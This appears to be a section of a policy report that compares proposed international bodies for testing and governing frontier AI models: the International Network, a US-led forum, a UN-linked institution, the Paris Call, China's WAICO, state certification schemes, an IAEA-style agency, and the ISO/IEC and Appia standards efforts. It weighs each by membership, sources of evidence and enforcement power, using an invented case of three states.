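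Governments, companies and researchers have proposed at least ten institutions to run all or part of the system. An official can compare them by asking who the members are, where the test evidence comes from, what the members recognise, what they can do to a state or company that refuses to take part, and what a state without a seat can do.

### The International Network as a permanent host

The International Network is a natural starting point because its members already test models together and have practice in working out why their scores differ. As a permanent host, it could keep the annex of approved tests, and its members could agree to accept each other's results. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI favours a similar arrangement, with a network of capable national institutions that would establish shared methods and recognise trusted evidence.

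The Network has no such role today. To take it on, the Network would need permanent staff, a budget that does not depend on one member, a rule for admitting new members and a way to inspect laboratories. It would also have no power over a developer that refused a test, unless a member's own law provided that power.

A harder problem is that each institute answers to its own government. The American centre, for example, has a duty to oppose foreign regulation, and joint tests would conflict with that duty if they gave a foreign regulator grounds to block an American model.

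C can read the Network's guidance but can join only if the members let it in. The members could make joining easier by opening the technical work to any laboratory, in any country, that matches their scores on a set of harmless tasks.

### A forum led by the United States

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a different host, a US-led international forum, in the Financial Times on 1 July 2026, two weeks after he and other AI executives met G7 leaders in France. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he wants government representatives, independent technical experts and others to agree on standards and analyse what models can do. The forum would also make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules.

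That offer of access would give the forum its power. If A led such a forum in the invented case, C would have a strong reason to join on whatever terms A offered, since 600 of C's 2,000 firms would need more than six months to replace A's model. C would get a more secure supply in return, but only if the rules also bound A's government. The Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June without accusing them of breaking any rule, so a developer's promise of access gives little security unless the US government makes the same promise.

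Altman's precedents include aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. They would treat C very differently from one another. Nearly every country belongs to the UN's aviation body, while the committee that writes international banking standards has members from only 28 jurisdictions.

On 21 September OpenAI again asked the United States to lead, this time by heading a coalition that would coordinate global AI standards (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Twelve days earlier, the company had called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, in a post by its global affairs chief (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The two requests complement each other because American law would impose duties on developers,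 and the coalition would encourage other countries to use compatible methods.

The best argument for both OpenAI proposals is that most leading developers are American, so rules that Washington opposes will not constrain them much. The obvious objection is that the United States, as leader, would be judging its own industry. SiliconANGLE adds that models are harder to inspect than aircraft because developers train them inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into. It also cites analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who urged the G7 to accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. Neither the forum nor the coalition exists yet.

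### The Call for Control and a UN-linked institution

The leaders of Norway and Finland launched a more inclusive plan, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on the same day as OpenAI's September request. It has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Press reports give the number of signatories as 20 or 22, and both figures have a basis in the text. The countries include Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

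The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in all regions have access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

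The statement proposing an international AI body creates no agency, names no thresholds and starts no testing regime, as Hindustan Times points out. Some reports made it sound stronger. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that the institution would set binding standards, but the word "binding" does not appear in the original statement. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the IAEA has inspectors and a treaty behind it.

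This is one of the most attractive proposals for State C, since any UN member could expect a place in the negotiations. The power to convene states could also be set up first, because it needs no inspectors. If a model scored above an agreed level on a hacking test, governments would meet before its release, and C's health ministry could describe what an attack would do to its hospitals.

The main weakness is that countries hosting the leading AI developers have stayed away. Most of the countries pushing for global safeguards use AI but do not host its leading developers, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου* (2026), a Greek account of Wall Street Journal reporting. Many analysts expect little from a global standards body without American and Chinese support. American support looks unlikely, as President Trump told the UN on 22 September that the United States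 rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has suggested a rival "technology stability" board, according to the same article.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil-rights group, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. cash.ch quotes him arguing that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing law and making developers liable. That may be faster, but European and American prosecutors would be enforcing laws that C had no part in making, and would probably put their own residents first.

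### The Paris Call

In November a smaller group of governments signed a declaration with developers. The French presidency and the Dutch and Canadian governments each published it under a different title: Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

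News reports disagree about who signed. Global News included Japan, but the Canadian government's list, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), does not. That list names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four civil-society organisations. The confusion may have arisen because the leaders of Japan and Britain also took part in the online meeting. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*, Japan's prime minister emphasised at the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

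Five of the six states had already signed the Call for Control, so the companies are the more important addition. BetaKit notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, clearer responsibilities for everyone in the industry, and early warnings of serious cyber and control incidents. Developers are to disclose known risks and build in ways to shut their models down. Developers and the governments also plan a public repository of risk assessments, which will omit sensitive details and follow a standard format so that readers can compare models.

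C would gain most from the repository. Its officials could see how A's model compared with others without a seat anywhere, and they could cite the entries when commenting on B's rule. But signatories don't have to accept each other's test results.

Critics focus on enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he does not object to its contents but that it will never work without regulators to follow it up. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. Still, outsiders can check whether the promise of a repository is kept. By November 2027 they will be able to see how many models it covers and whether any developer has published an unfavorable result for its own model.

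### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than the other governments in setting up a formal organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. Eight more joined shortly afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). In November, Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) relayed a Foreign Ministry statement that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China's legislature had ratified the agreement.

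WAICO is an independent body outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). In August it was still settling its leadership and governance. When China proposed it in 2025, an official said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Since then, Chinese officials have talked more about training and practical cooperation than about testing models. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, describes an offer of 5,000 training places for developing countries.

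WAICO's main strength is its membership. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed* lists ten African countries among the original signatories, whereas the International Network has one. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). C could join before the members had written any standards.

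But China proposed WAICO, hosts it, ratified it first and is the only one of the 29 that builds frontier models. WAICO therefore has the same flaw as a forum led by the United States, and it has no power over American developers. Before joining, C should find out how members vote, who pays the staff and whether anyone could investigate a Chinese model without China's consent.

A state that joins one body can still take part in the others. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa joined WAICO in July and signed the Call for Control in September, and Kenya also belongs to the International Network.

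### Certifying countries instead of companies

None of these bodies has a clear way to deal with a country that refuses to cooperate. Robert Trager and colleagues made that problem central to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or individual models. The plan excludes military AI.

Under this proposal, governments would agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Each state would write the standards into its own law, and its own regulator would license and supervise developers. An international body would then audit each state and certify it if it has adequate rules and enforces them. Certified states would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified states or relied on such AI anywhere in their supply chains. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other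 inputs to uncertified states. The body could make both restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state could not get the benefits of certification while continuing this trade with uncertified states.

Certifying states lets one audit cover every developer in a country, and the auditors do not need to see each company's secrets. Governments are also more likely to admit inspectors to a ministry than to a private laboratory. But the auditors have to judge whether a regulator is competent, which is harder than checking a test score.

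#### Whether states would join

Suppose there are ten countries of equal size, and each earns $10 million a year from selling AI products in each of the other nine. Meeting the standard costs a country $35 million a year. If three countries are certified, an outsider loses $30 million in sales and prefers to stay out. If four are certified, it loses $40 million and prefers to join. Three founders could not hold the scheme together, since each would lose only $20 million by leaving. Five could, because each would lose $40 million, and the other five countries would then want to join too. (The figures are invented, and they leave out the safety benefits.)

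Real countries are not equal, and this matters in the invented case. C's developer earns 40% of its revenue in B, so the threat of an import ban would put heavy pressure on C. If A refused certification, B could punish it only by taking A's model away from 5,000 of B's own firms, 1,000 of which would need over six months to switch, so B would be tempted to make an exception. The plan would therefore put the most pressure on C, even though A builds the frontier model.

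A chip ban is similarly limited, because it could hurt a country that imports its chips but does not threaten the country whose companies design them.

The import ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a pump with help from an uncertified model. Buyers may not know either, as Cursor's late disclosure about its coding model showed. Banning the models themselves at the border would be simpler, but it wouldn't remove open weights that people have already downloaded.

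#### The aviation and shipping models

Trager and colleagues borrow from the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and money laundering controls. The money laundering body, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), kept a list of non-cooperative countries that led states with no vote on it to change their laws.

Almost every state belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets minimum standards and audits governments' safety oversight. ICAO cannot close a country's airports, so the penalties come from other states. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, assesses for itself whether foreign governments meet ICAO's standards. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico did not. Until September 2023, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States, though American airlines could still add routes to Mexico.

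The pressure led Mexico to change its law, and the country regained its rating. But the case also shows how a certified country's companies can profit while a neighbour is uncertified. If B made the final decision about C, B's developers would have a reason to lobby against C's certificate.

Shipping has more trouble with states that compete to be lenient. An owner can register a ship in a country where they do no other business, and that country is mainly responsible for enforcing the safety rules. The International Maritime Organization audits these states, but much of the enforcement happens in port, where local inspectors can board foreign ships and detain unsafe ones. An AI developer might similarly move its legal home to a certified but lax state. B would then need to test the developer's model, much as a port inspects a foreign ship. Certification of states could reduce the number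 of these tests but could not replace them.

#### States that did not write the standard

C's developer could lose its sales in B because C's regulator was understaffed, even if its model were the safest in the world. C would have to build a complete oversight system for one frontier developer, while A could spread the cost of its system over a whole industry.

The WTO has dealt with a similar dispute. In the 1990s India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged a United States ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the aim of protecting turtles but ruled against the way the United States had applied the ban. American officials had demanded essentially the same rules as their own, and had turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when the crew had used the approved nets. They had also negotiated seriously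 with some countries and not with others. The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and made a serious effort to negotiate with the complainants. Malaysia challenged the revised system, but the WTO upheld it in 2001.

An AI certification body could adopt the same corrections. It could accept different rules that achieve the same safety aim, negotiate with every state before the bans begin, and let a developer from an uncertified state qualify by having its model tested at an approved laboratory. The last change would weaken the pressure on C to regulate, since its developer would no longer need C's certificate, but it would be fairer and would give B direct evidence about the model.

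States also need a vote on the standards. Every ICAO member helps elect the council that adopts its standards, and can report a difference if it cannot comply with one. Without similar rights, C would be in the same position as the countries on FATF's list.

### A nuclear-style agency

In a 2025 paper on institutions for frontier AI, the AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield proposed starting with national rules tied to the amount of computing power a developer uses. An International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would then monitor those rules and bring them closer together. The agency could grow out of the network of institutes. A separate agreement would bar states without a certified system of frontier regulation from importing advanced chips.

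Chips are a better point of control than finished products because few companies can manufacture the most advanced chips, frontier developers need many of them, and the data centres that house them are hard to hide. Building on the Network would also give the agency experienced evaluators from the start. The agency's inspectors could check where the chips were while the institutes tested the models.

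Until the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors looked mainly at sites that governments had declared, and they missed much of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. In 1997 the agency adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it. AI inspectors who visited only declared data centres could be misled in the same way. Developers may also need fewer chips each year to reach the same ability, because algorithms improve.

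States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. C might accept a similar bargain if the agency guaranteed its supply of chips and its firms' access to models. But the nuclear treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the same inspections as everyone else. If the United States and China asked for a similar exemption, the agency would inspect C's data centres more strictly than those where developers build the most capable models.

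### Standards committees and the Appia Foundation

Governments could also agree on test methods before they agree on any political institution. SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, is the main place to do this. Singapore, which has no frontier developer, is using the committee to promote a common way of testing generative AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore pushes for global standard to test generative AI*. ISO does not certify anyone, but any competent laboratory could use the finished standard, and governments could refer to it in their laws.

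C's standards body could join SC 42 as a participating member and vote. To approve a draft, ISO and IEC normally require two thirds of the participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. If 40 participating members voted and nobody abstained, 11 could block a draft. C could plausibly find ten other countries whose firms build on foreign models. Writing a good test would be harder than blocking a bad one, and the committee may take years to finish a document, by which time developers might no longer build the kind of model it covers.

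The Appia Foundation could fill in the details faster. OpenAI helped found it, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that runs shared technology projects, hosts it. According to OpenAI, Appia will write open, modular specifications that turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing models, infrastructure and applications. Independent assessors would check products against these criteria. If this worked, a laboratory in country A could produce a report that a regulator in country B and a customer in country C could interpret in the same way.

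Developers know better than anyone how their systems fail, so their help with these specifications is valuable. But they also have a conflict of interest, which could matter even if nobody falsified results. Suppose a specification let evaluators stop at 10 million tokens per task, although AISI's scores on some hacking tests kept rising well beyond that limit. A developer's model could pass an honest test under that specification, and B would underestimate what the model could do.

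OpenAI's announcement gives neither Appia's funding sources nor its voting rules. Linux Foundation projects commonly depend on membership fees, and the highest-paying companies often get seats on the governing board. An official should therefore read Appia's charter before citing its specifications in a rule. "Open" may mean only that anyone can read and use a specification, while a few paying members decide what goes into it. Appia could limit the problem by publishing who funds and drafts each specification, capping developers' share of the votes, and reserving places for independent evaluators and smaller states. Governments should keep safety thresholds out of Appia's specifications.

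OpenAI also works in SC 42 and NIST's AI consortium, helped found the industry's Frontier Model Forum, and signed the Paris Call. If several of these bodies recommended the same test, a government should check whether they reached that view independently.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Members | Source of evidence | What is recognised | Power over those who refuse | Place for states without a seat |
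|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network as host | The Network exists; this role is only an idea | Ten founding members, including the EU | Members' own and joint tests | Each other's test results | None | Can read its guidance; can join if members agree |
| Altman's forum | Proposal | Governments and experts, led by the US | The forum's own analysis | Compliance with its standards | Loss of access to models | Must join and follow the rules to get access |
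| OpenAI's standards coalition | Proposal | Countries that accept US leadership | National institutes | Shared technical standards | Only members' own laws | Depends on who may join |
| UN-linked institution | Proposal; 20 countries and the European Commission want UN members to explore it | Potentially every UN member | Independent evaluators | Undecided | Undecided | A seat as a UN member |
| Paris Call | Signed; the framework and repository are still to come | Six states, ten companies, four civil-society groups | Developers' assessments and independent tests | Nothing yet beyond a common format | Bad publicity | Can sign, or just use the repository |
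| WAICO | Founded; China has ratified | 38 countries | Undecided | Undecided | None so far | Can join early |
| Trager's certification body | Proposal | Certified states | Audits of national regulators | A state's oversight system | Import bans and export controls | Must meet the standard or lose trade |
| Belfield's agency | Proposal | States with frontier rules | Checks on national rules and data centres | A state's frontier rules | No advanced chips | Accepts checks in return for chips |
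| ISO/IEC, with Singapore's draft | The committee exists; the test standard is a draft | National standards bodies | Any competent laboratory | A test method | None, unless a law or contract requires it | Can join and vote |
| Appia Foundation | Founded; specifications still to come | OpenAI and other participants | Independent assessors | Conformity with its specifications | None, unless a law or contract requires it | Can use the specifications; influence depends on its charter |

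The existing bodies have little power over anyone who refuses to cooperate, and none of the proposed bodies with strong powers has been created. This is probably because governments join voluntary bodies easily but would want to know who else was bound before accepting a trade ban.

### Which could work together

Several of these bodies do different jobs, so governments need not choose one. SC 42 could standardise how laboratories run and record a test. Network members could check that they get the same results from that test, and A and B could accept those results under their own agreement. The Paris repository could publish the parts that were safe to release. The United States would not have to join anything new for this, since it already belongs to the Network and SC 42. China works in SC 42 but not in the Network, so common test methods are probably the easiest place for the two countries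 to start.

Appia's specifications could also feed into SC 42. A Linux Foundation affiliate may submit finished specifications to ISO and IEC for a vote, and two of the foundation's software specifications became international standards this way in 2020 and 2021. If Appia took this route, C could vote on a text that companies had already written, so it would do better to comment while they were drafting it.

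WAICO's training could help C's engineers run a laboratory whose results the Network's members would trust, but only if it used the same methods as the Network. Kenya, as a member of both organizations, would be well placed to arrange this.

Trager's certification body and Belfield's agency are also compatible, because a state could need the same certificate to export AI products and to import chips. A proposal that relies on exclusion is much harder to combine with a rival one. If an American-led group and a Chinese-led group each refused products from states that the other had certified, C's firms could sell to only one of the groups.
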